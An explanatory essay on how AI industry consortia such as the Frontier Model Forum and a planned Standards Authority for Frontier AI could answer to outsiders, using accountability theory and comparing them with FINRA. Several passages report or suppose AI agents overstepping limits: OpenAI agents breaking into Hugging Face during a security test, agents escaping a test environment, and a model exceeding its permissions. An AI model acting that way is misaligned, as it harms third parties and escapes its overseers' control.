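# Holding AI consortia and shared compute bodies accountable to outside representatives

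## What it means to hold a shared AI body to account

An AI consortium is a body through which two or more AI developers make decisions or do work together. Its members might write common safety standards, or agree on when each of them may train its next model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They intend to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026). A shared compute body is an institution that owns, buys or allocates large-scale computing power for several parties. One example is EuroHPC, through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers together.

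Both kinds of body make decisions that affect people who have no seat in them. When frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, agree on a weak safety test, everyone those models affect bears the risk. When a compute body gives one laboratory a month of machine time, another goes without. An outside representative acts for affected people or institutions that are not members, owners or staff of the body. A representative might sit on a board, in a parliament or on an advisory panel, and the title alone is a poor guide to what they can do there.

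### Why a joint decision is harder to challenge

When one company makes a decision, its critics know whom to blame, but in a joint body each member can say that the others outvoted it or that it only followed the common rule. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, called this the problem of many hands in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. He listed four ways to assign responsibility. A critic can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member for everything the group did, or each person for his or her own part. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest, but it works only if somebody recorded who did what. Holding the organisation responsible is simpler, but a consortium that owns little and employs few people has little to lose, and its members may be content for it to take the blame.

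Many parties already shared responsibility for AI before anyone proposed a consortium. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes responsibility as running along a supply chain, from the developer of a model to the firm that builds an application on it and then to the user. A joint body adds a layer above the developer.

Competition also stops being a check on the members, at least on whatever they have agreed. Customers can go to a rival if one developer postpones a model, but not if all of them do. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide from October 2026, warns that an agreed slowdown can look like competitors restricting output, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four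 consumers are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on this ground over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Their complaint is built from the companies' own public statements, so a quiet agreement would have left them with much less evidence. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the harm at issue is to paid subscribers, a small part of the public that a decision about pace affects.

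The loss of competition is easy to overrate, because competition serves customers who want more, sooner, and does much less for people harmed by someone else's product. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe the years since ChatGPT as a race to the bottom. Losing competition is therefore a reason to want some other check on a joint body, but not a good reason to think that developers should never act together.

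The third difficulty is that regulators and electorates are national. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. The duties would fall on companies that wish to operate in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The regulator could press each company about its own conduct, but it would have no obvious power over a vote that several companies took together in another country. American law applies to all three founders of the planned standards authority, but Australians do not elect the people who write or enforce it.

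A shared compute body is somewhat different. If governments fund it, it is indirectly accountable to their parliaments, and a scientist it turns away may be able to buy computing time from a commercial supplier. But if several governments fund it, each parliament can question only its own minister, who is just one of many people involved in the body's decisions.

### Information, debate and consequences

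People use the word accountability loosely. In December 2026 King Charles III presented a set of accountability principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. One principle says that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) adds that the guidelines are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. A company could sincerely endorse that principle without having to explain itself to anyone in particular.

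Bovens had complained of this usage nearly twenty years earlier, likening the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, the specific person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify that conduct. The forum could be a minister, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

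Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, and it has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did and with what results, and explains anything that went wrong. The forum can then question the actor and dispute the facts or the legitimacy of its conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a difficult appearance before television cameras. Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence. Some scholars would drop the third stage from the definition, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes giving an account from sharing information voluntarily.

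The forum does not always impose consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce anything. They report to a parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the agency.

Under this definition, publishing a safety report and inviting comments on a draft standard both fall short of accountability, though a consortium could easily offer either. Publishing a report is transparency, which helps because a forum needs facts, but it gives no particular reader a right to question the consortium. Inviting comments is consultation, which happens before the decision and doesn't require anyone to justify the result afterwards.

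More accountability is not always better. Bovens describes organisations that answer to many forums with clashing criteria, and he warns that very strict control can stifle managers' creativity and leave an agency obsessed with rules. That is a real drawback for a body that may need to react within days to a dangerous model.

### Answering to delegators or to the affected

Bovens's definition leaves open who should sit in the forum. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, two American political scientists, had worked on that question in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), which separates two models. In the delegation model, a power-holder answers to those who entrusted it with the power. In the participation model, it answers to those whom its decisions affect. A democratic election satisfies both, because voters hand over the power and live with the results.

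In other cases the models lead to different conclusions. Grant and Keohane's main illustration is the World Bank, which governments created and fund. It uses weighted voting, in which each member's vote counts in proportion to its money or another agreed measure, so the major financial powers control its executive board. The Bank is therefore quite strictly accountable to the US Treasury and hardly at all to the poor people who live with its projects, which is why its officials and campaigners are both right when they disagree about whether it answers to anyone.

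An AI consortium could easily end up in the same position. Its staff would answer to the member companies, and the companies to their shareholders. That is a working chain of delegation, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. They have a similar worry about informal networks of officials from different governments, where cooperation could easily become collusion against everyone else unless the participants' interests differ enough for them to restrain one another. Rival developers do have different interests, until they agree. (Both accounts grew out of the study of governments and international organisations, and how far a company resembles a state is a question of its own.)

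The participation model is hard to apply because "affected" has no natural boundary. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a place in OPEC's deliberations. There is also no global public that could elect a representative. They suggest more modest substitutes, such as treating the people subject to a particular rule as the affected group, or using public notice and comment.

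Grant and Keohane also list seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI consortium, which they did not discuss.

| Mechanism | Who holds the powerful to account | A possible form in an AI consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders, over their subordinates | The chief executive dismisses an official |
| Supervisory | States, over an organisation they oversee | A government agency reviews the body's rules |
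| Fiscal | Funders | Members or a government withhold money |
| Legal | Courts | A judge rules that an agreement is unlawful |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Customers leave, if they have somewhere to go |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other laboratories stop cooperating |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Bad publicity costs the members trust |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mainly on delegated power, although citizens can also take part where the law lets them sue. Market, peer and reputational accountability are open to more people, but they depend on widely available information, which a body can withhold by meeting in private.

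### Representatives, auditors and regulators

An independent evaluator or auditor is an outside expert who checks a developer's claims and reports on them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* argues that users, civil society and policymakers need trustworthy information, which outsiders can supply through audits, researcher access and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed going further. According to Holland & Knight's summary, evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests frontier models, would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator might know more about a training run than any official does, but would not represent anyone and, like Bovens's audit office, would need to report to someone with power.

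Regulators use their power to apply law, so they can do more about unlawful conduct than about a decision that is lawful but unwise. This limit matters most for a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, because the disputed rules may be ones that no legislature wrote. A public supervisor, a government agency with legal power to approve, reverse or replace a private body's decisions, can partly make up for this limit.

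An outside representative's job is to press the interests of people outside the body, including on matters that no statute covers and no audit can settle. The record in AI is discouraging so far. Percy and d'Avila Garcez write that companies' boards of external observers could not drive change from within, so those involved took their concerns to the public, which alienated the insiders further. Outsiders may achieve little on any board, or these outsiders may have achieved little because their seats were advisory, which let them comment but not vote on decisions. Percy and d'Avila Garcez call such arrangements "disempowered", which suggests the second explanation.

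Representatives may also not really speak for anyone. Grant and Keohane note that few campaign groups answer to anybody beyond their donors and members. In 1995 Greenpeace ran a costly campaign against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar installation in the North Sea. It claimed that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, and later had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount.

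### The five questions

Put together, the two accounts yield five questions that apply to any shared body, whatever its legal form:

1. Who can demand information from it?
2. Who can demand answers?
3. What can they block or change?
4. Whom can they remove?
5. Who chose them?

Information and answers are Bovens's first two stages. His third becomes two questions here because different people often hold the power to stop a decision and the power to dismiss those who made it. The last question comes from Grant and Keohane, who argue that information and sanctions are not enough unless people also recognise the forum's right to judge.

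The two accounts disagree about whether the power to block a decision counts as accountability. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact, so they class a presidential veto as one of the "checks and balances" and impeachment as accountability. Bovens counts the veto as a consequence. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Grant and Keohane also want to restrain abuses of power and study other constraints for that reason. There is still a practical reason to ask about blocking in the case of AI, because a judgement made after a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control comes too late.

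### An invented example: the three-month delay

In this invented case, three frontier developers, A, B and C, belong to a joint body. Each appoints one director, and the board decides by majority. After a worrying test result, the directors agree that no member will start its next large training run for three months. C then asks for an exemption, arguing that it has already rented the chips and that its model is meant for drug research. A and C vote in favour, B votes against, and C starts training. Outside the body, a hospital chain had planned its year around A's next model and now has to wait. A patients' charity, also outside the body, takes the test result seriously and thinks nobody should be training anything.

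The three companies know everything, but outsiders may have little power to demand information from them. An evaluator inside C would see the run begin, but her contract might bind her to silence. A regulator of the kind Australia plans would receive rapid reports of incidents, but it is doubtful that a postponed run, or an exemption from the postponement, would count as one. The hospitals and the charity will probably learn of it from a journalist, if at all.

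Each company's own board can demand answers from the director it sent. A parliamentary committee can try to summon executives within its jurisdiction. If C's chief executive appears, he can say that the joint body granted the exemption, and the body's chair can say that two of the three members wanted it. The charity can write to ask for an explanation, but it can't require a reply.

B cannot block the exemption. It could walk out and resume its own training, but that would make things worse from the charity's point of view. A court could intervene, but it would probably block the delay rather than the exemption. A judge applying antitrust law would look much harder at the delay, because it restricts output, than at the exemption, which loosens that restriction. Such a challenge is a real possibility. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the American authorities'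 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information does not necessarily settle the legality of agreements about the pace of development. The court is the strongest outside power here, and it could help the hospitals but not the charity.

A, B and C can each recall their own director. Shareholders might replace a company's whole board, but C's shareholders have little reason to, because they have just gained three months on their rivals. No outsider can dismiss anyone, and no outsider chose any of the people who took part, unless one counts the voters who directly or indirectly chose a judge or legislator in a single country.

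Now suppose the body adds a public member. With an advisory seat, she hears of C's request before the vote and can ask C to justify it, but the request still passes. With a voting seat, she can side with B, and the exemption fails because a two-to-two tie is not a majority. If the body weights votes by each member's spending on computing power, her vote has no weight. If the three companies picked her, they can decline to renew her term, and she will vote knowing that. It is also unclear whom she would represent, since the hospitals want the delay lifted and the charity wants it to cover everyone.

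## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

No existing body can order AI developers to stop training for three months, as the board in the invented example did. The closest real-world counterparts are the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members. Its staff publish technical reports and short briefs, for example on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only companies that develop frontier models, as the Forum defines them, can join, so the hospital chain and the patients' charity in the example could not become members.

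In their launch announcement, the founders promised outsiders an advisory board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy. It is unclear whether they ever formed it. The board might not have made much difference, because the same announcement left the charter, the funding and the executive board to the founding companies, and advisory board members would have had no vote on those matters.

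Outsiders lose little by not having a vote while the Forum mostly publishes research and circulates warnings. Their lack of seats would matter more at the planned Authority, because it would write rules.

### From a federal proposal to a private plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test frontier models before developers release them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for computing power for large-scale tests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and compared it with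 FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms.

That same month, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and code. The break-in was one reason common standards came to seem more urgent, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting.

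李 also gives the most detailed account of how the plan moved from the White House to the companies. The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight, and the effort stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government became more involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to insufficient support for the draft order inside the administration. Both explanations may well be true. In both accounts, the companies first asked for a body with federal oversight and turned to a private one when they couldn't get it.

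On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that the industry should slow down. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent access to their work.
2. Developers coordinate with one another on the pace of progress.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Hassabis replied that the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google.

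The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported on 24 September that the Authority (SAFA) was planned to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report. A later claim that SAFA has formally launched is unconfirmed, so it is safer to keep treating SAFA as a plan.

### What the Authority would do

李 lists four tasks for the Authority. It would support third-party testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how each laboratory should carry out its existing voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditing organisations and individual auditors.

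As reported, the Authority's work would not include slowing AI development or deciding when anyone may train a model, although people often discuss the plan together with Amodei's essay, which appeared within two weeks of it. The Authority could still come to influence such decisions through its work on voluntary commitments. If a laboratory has promised to pause when a model passes some danger threshold, whoever specifies how to measure the threshold and what counts as a pause has considerable influence over whether the laboratory ever stops.

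The working group has not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex systems. They want to supplement CAISI's tests. It remains open how the two bodies would divide the work and what would happen if CAISI considered a model dangerous and the Authority did not.

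The Authority's reach is just as uncertain. The working group does not expect Meta or the many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, to be in the first round of assessments. The standards could still apply to them later if their models become capable enough, and the Authority would itself write the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. It is hard to see how a private body could compel a company that never joined, but it might not need to if large customers, insurers or a future law adopted its certificate as the normal proof of safety.

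Stan writes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out, so there is no public account of what would happen even to a member that broke the rules. The Authority might expel the member, publish a finding or do nothing. Expulsion is an odd penalty for a body of three, since a member that dislikes the rules can also leave. If Google left, the standards would cover only two companies, and those two might be reluctant to risk that by enforcing the rules against it. Hassabis's proposal for industry funding adds to the difficulty, because the Authority would lose a large share of its income if any of its three large contributors left.

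The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says nobody has formally contacted some of the people on the list. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

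These are serious candidates, and a former official of either party could bring some independence of mind, but that is a personal quality the next chief executive may not have. The scientific candidates also show how small the pool of experts is. Barnes's organisation evaluates the laboratories' models and might seek certification from the body she would advise, and Christiano would advise on standards for a company he already has a tie to. Rules on conflicts of interest could deal with both cases, but they would not make either adviser a representative of people outside the field.

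### The five questions applied to both bodies

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | Members, from one another | Probably the Authority, from its members, under its reporting rules |
| Who can demand answers? | The member companies | The member companies |
| What can outsiders block or change? | Nothing | Nothing in the plan so far |
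| Whom can outsiders remove? | Nobody | Nobody in the plan so far |
| Who chose the outsiders? | The companies would have chosen the advisory board | There are no outside seats in the plan so far |

The answers for the Authority could change before it opens, since much of its design is unfinished. They are easier to judge by considering a particular outsider. Hugging Face is a good example because frontier agents have already harmed it, and it has no seat in the body that would write the rules for those agents.

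If a similar break-in happened a month after the Authority opened, and the developer noticed it promptly, the developer would send the Authority a report. Hugging Face might receive a copy, a summary or nothing, depending on rules that the developers had written. If Hugging Face thought the report played down what happened, it could complain, but the Authority's staff would have no duty to answer a company that is not a member. It could also propose a rule that every cybersecurity test must run on machines with no route to the internet, but the Authority might not adopt it, and Hugging Face could not stop the next test while the proposal was being discussed.

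Hugging Face can sue, go to the police or talk to journalists, whether or not the Authority exists. These powers come from general law and publicity, and they work best once something has gone wrong and somebody can show damage. The Authority would add useful information if it published its incident reports. If it kept them confidential, outsiders could be slightly worse off than before, because a developer could say that it had reported the matter to the proper body and do nothing more.

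Members of the Authority would gain more, because each would learn about its rivals' incidents, which could prevent some accidents. A laboratory that hears how another company's agents got out of their test environment can check its own environment the same day. The public would benefit from this sharing, but it would not make the members accountable to outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

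Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its release and have limited time with it. Evaluators in Amodei's plan would instead have "permanent, employee-level access", as he wrote in a post quoted by ETV Bharat.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked during a security test. A check on a finished product just before its release can easily miss what happens in such a test, but an evaluator already on site might have noticed what the agents were doing in time to warn somebody.

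An evaluator can also check whether a company is doing what it says. If three developers agreed to delay their next training runs, each would worry that the others were training in secret. Evaluators with access to all three could find out fairly quickly. Without them, the coordination in Amodei's plan would depend on trust between competitors. The companies therefore benefit from the evaluators too, which is one reason to expect the commitment to last.

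None of this makes an evaluator a representative. Her job is to establish the facts, and many disputes about frontier AI remain even when everyone agrees on them. Suppose she reports that a new model exceeded its permissions in two out of a hundred test runs. The hospitals in the earlier example might still want the model next month, and the charity might want the company to abandon it. More access would not help her decide whose wishes should prevail. If she argued for one side, the company and the other side would both have reason to doubt her next measurements.

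She also holds her position on the company's terms. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and a company can usually withdraw such a commitment without anyone else's agreement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's AI safety proposals of November include independent monitors in the laboratories and emergency shutdowns. A monitor whose position was created by statute would be harder to remove, and could report to an official with the power to act on her findings. She still would not speak for the hospitals or the charity, but a legislature that some of them helped to elect would have decided what she looks for.

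### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an agreement that some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. The group is wider than the three companies behind the Authority and includes the two firms whose leaders had spoken out against new oversight.

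A White House task force is responsible for the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December, its officials met the companies and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for internal controls meant to catch models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

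Reporters disagree about how binding the agreement is. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. Because the agreement is voluntary and has no known penalty, the deadlines bind companies only in that missing one would be embarrassing. They still have some value because six companies have publicly accepted the same dates, so a journalist can ask each of them on 1 January who its auditor is.

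Almost everybody with a part in the accord works for the companies or answers to them. Each company hires its own auditor and can replace it unless the contract says otherwise. Members of a board committee may be independent of the managers, but as directors they still have duties to the company and its shareholders. The Authority is supposed to certify auditors but may not open before 2027, so the companies will probably have hired theirs before anyone has decided what qualifies someone to audit frontier AI.

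The task force is the exception, since its members are government officials. It can call the companies to a meeting, ask about progress and publish a statement, which covers the information and debate stages of Bovens's definition, at least when the companies cooperate. Elected politicians can also put pressure on the task force. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to its chair, Jay Clayton, to ask for faster work on defensive AI tools and for security standards for autonomous agents. But if a company refuses to cooperate, Clayton has no known power under the accord to punish it.

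### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III's principles have even fewer mechanisms for carrying them out. He gathered about 60 people, many from the technology industry, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran further talks and published ten principles on 4 December.

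Some of the ten principles are too general to settle any argument, such as the principle that AI should serve people and the environment. Others are more specific, such as the requirements that decisions to kill, to convict or to deny someone medical care remain human, and that international agreement set limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) also lists the principle that power brings responsibility and should not go unchecked. The document also contains the sentence "Technical power confers no right to govern", which is close to critics' complaint about a private standards body.

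It is unclear whether the principles have signatories. LaCasse refers to signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) says that the companies helped with the drafting, that none has formally signed, and that there is no enforcement or duty to report. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers to participants and contributors, which fits the second account better. It also describes the talks as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which company argued for which sentence or what the companies refused to accept. The National reported that Hassabis said at the launch that the deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone". People from universities and civil society attended the reception, but it is unclear whether they had much influence on the text.

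The King is an outsider to the companies, with no vote in them or power over them, and nobody affected by AI chose him for this role. He can, however, get busy people into a room. In an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributed this partly to the cachet of Buckingham Palace. Such prestige works through reputation, which is the weakest of the mechanisms Grant and Keohane list when outsiders cannot see what a company does. Without reports to compare, outsiders would usually discover a breach of the principles only by accident.

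The principles may matter more as the basis for a treaty. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Companies that have publicly praised a principle will find it harder to oppose the same words in a treaty, which could create inspectors and penalties. Such a treaty is a long way off and depends on governments that have not yet agreed to anything.

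### The critics and the companies' reply

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a 13 September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he objects to who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests they protect, but not to having rules.

Safety rules could plausibly favour the firms that write them, even if everyone involved is sincere. Tests and audits cost roughly the same for small and large developers, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. A rule may also depend on a developer being able to monitor how people use its model and withdraw it if necessary, which is possible when the model runs on the company's own servers but not once thousands of people have downloaded it. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this sort of barrier to open-model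 developers. The concern is weaker for the Authority's first year, when the founders would mostly be imposing costs on themselves, but becomes stronger if the standards later extend to companies that did not help write them.

Other critics are more concerned about the public than about rival firms. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and in an open letter to Congress in December he proposed a separate AI regulator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep deciding by themselves. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new one.

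Zuckerberg and Huang oppose the plan for the opposite reason. They think each company should answer for the safety of its own products, without coordination. That would avoid a cartel, but outsiders would have no common standard to hold companies to, and the public would have no representative, as under the opposing position.

The companies can reply that they asked for a public supervisor and did not get one. That reply deserves some weight, since the White House reportedly told them to go first. They can add that they have the expertise. According to ETV Bharat, people in the industry worry that CAISI lacks the technical skill and money to examine the newest systems properly, and Hassabis's case for industry funding starts from the same problem. The companies can also move faster. The Authority was proposed in July and a working group could open it early in 2027, while Congress, by 李's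 account, was making slow progress before the midterm elections.

The argument from expertise is the least convincing of these, because it supports giving CAISI more money as much as it supports creating a private body. Industry could provide that money through a fee without choosing who spends it. The need for expertise also doesn't explain why the public should have no seats. A patients' representative could vote without designing the tests, just as lay members of hospital boards vote without performing surgery.

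Speed is a better argument for starting without a supervisor, at least for rules about urgent dangers, because an imperfect reporting standard in January is probably more useful than a perfect one two years later. But it doesn't justify going without a supervisor permanently. The companies could write into the Authority's charter a date by which it must accept outside directors or public oversight, but nothing in the reported plan suggests that they have.

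Congress's absence may also be temporary. Hashim and colleagues describe a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation, and the next Congress, under Democratic control, is preparing for new debates on AI safety. The three companies asked for federal oversight in 2026, so they would find it awkward to refuse it in 2027. By then, though, the Authority might have a staff, a set of standards and a list of certified auditors, and legislators in a hurry would be tempted to approve the existing arrangements.

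## A private regulator under a public supervisor, on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis took as his model, is a private, not-for-profit regulator that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises it. The planned Standards Authority would have no such supervisor.

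The law also requires brokerages that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a rule cannot resign and keep trading. Google, however, could still train models after leaving the Authority.

### The board and the SEC

Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The word "public" is a little misleading, because FINRA's by-laws define a public governor mainly as someone without a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation, so a retired professor who has never represented investors would qualify.

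Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The board itself appoints the public governors from candidates proposed by a nominating committee. A saver who lost money to a dishonest broker has no say in choosing or removing them. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a worry about "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public members pull the board away from the public's priorities.

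The public majority still matters because it stops the firms from outvoting everyone else. But most of the power outsiders have over FINRA lies with the SEC, whose commissioners the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The SEC can inspect FINRA's records and, after a hearing, remove a governor who has wilfully broken the law or abused the office. It can also change any FINRA rule at any time, as federal judge Beryl Howell stressed in a 2026 ruling quoted in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

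### One rule: the $25,000 minimum for day traders

Day traders buy and sell the same security within a day, often with money borrowed from their broker. FINRA used to require customers who did this regularly to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. It wanted to drop the minimum and instead have brokers check that customers hold enough of their own money for the risks they take during the day.

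FINRA needed the SEC's approval to make this change. It filed a draft on 29 December 2025, and the SEC published it for comment on 14 January (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2026). The SEC then gave itself up to 90 days to decide (PolicyRisk, 2026) and approved the rule on 14 April, the ninetieth day after publication. FINRA had amended the draft in the meantime, and the SEC announced and approved the amendment in the same order. The rule took effect on 4 June, but brokers have until October 2027 to apply it (Charles Schwab, *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum*).

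Anyone could comment on the draft, and the SEC wrote in its order that the public "overwhelmingly supported" it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day Trading Limit for Small Investors* (2026). That support is less reassuring than it sounds, because brokers gain business from looser rules on day trading and keen traders gain freedom, which gave both a reason to write in. Someone who will lose their savings in 2028 because the minimum was removed does not yet know that the rule affects them. Many people whom a future AI model might harm are in the same position.

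In Bovens's terms, inviting comments is only consultation. The SEC's review is more than consultation because FINRA has to justify its draft to officials who can refuse it.

### One expulsion: Alpine Securities

During a 2018 examination of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, FINRA discovered that the firm intended to charge customers an account fee of $5,000 a month, according to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*. FINRA later said that most of the customers did not know about the fee or that Alpine was taking their cash and securities to cover it.

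FINRA filed a complaint against Alpine in 2019. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that the firm had misused customers' money, traded without authorisation and charged unfair prices. The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to pay back more than $2.3 million and stop the violations.

Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee that can uphold, change or reverse a panel's decision. FINRA does not enforce a sanction while such an appeal is under way, according to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*. So Alpine stayed in business, and in October 2022 it sued FINRA, arguing that the regulator's powers were unconstitutional.

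In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine. It had concluded that the firm had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, taking over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that the attempt failed because the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in November 2024 that the SEC had to review the expulsion first.

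Meanwhile the ordinary appeal continued. In March 2025 the Council upheld part of the panel's decision and again expelled Alpine, but cut the restitution to just over $800,000. Alpine appealed to the SEC on 7 April and twice asked to change the timetable for written arguments. On 1 October a lapse in government funding stopped every pending SEC proceeding, as the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* recounts.

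The SEC does not appear to have decided Alpine's appeal yet. FINRA filed its complaint about seven years ago, but it cannot carry out the expulsion until the SEC decides. If the SEC rules against Alpine, the firm can still go to a federal appeals court.

These steps protect a firm from being put out of business by mistake, but they do much less for its customers. When the Council cut the restitution, Alpine could still appeal what remained, but its customers had no comparable right to ask the SEC to restore the amount cut. Anyone may comment on a FINRA rule, but normally only the disciplined firm can challenge how FINRA applied it.

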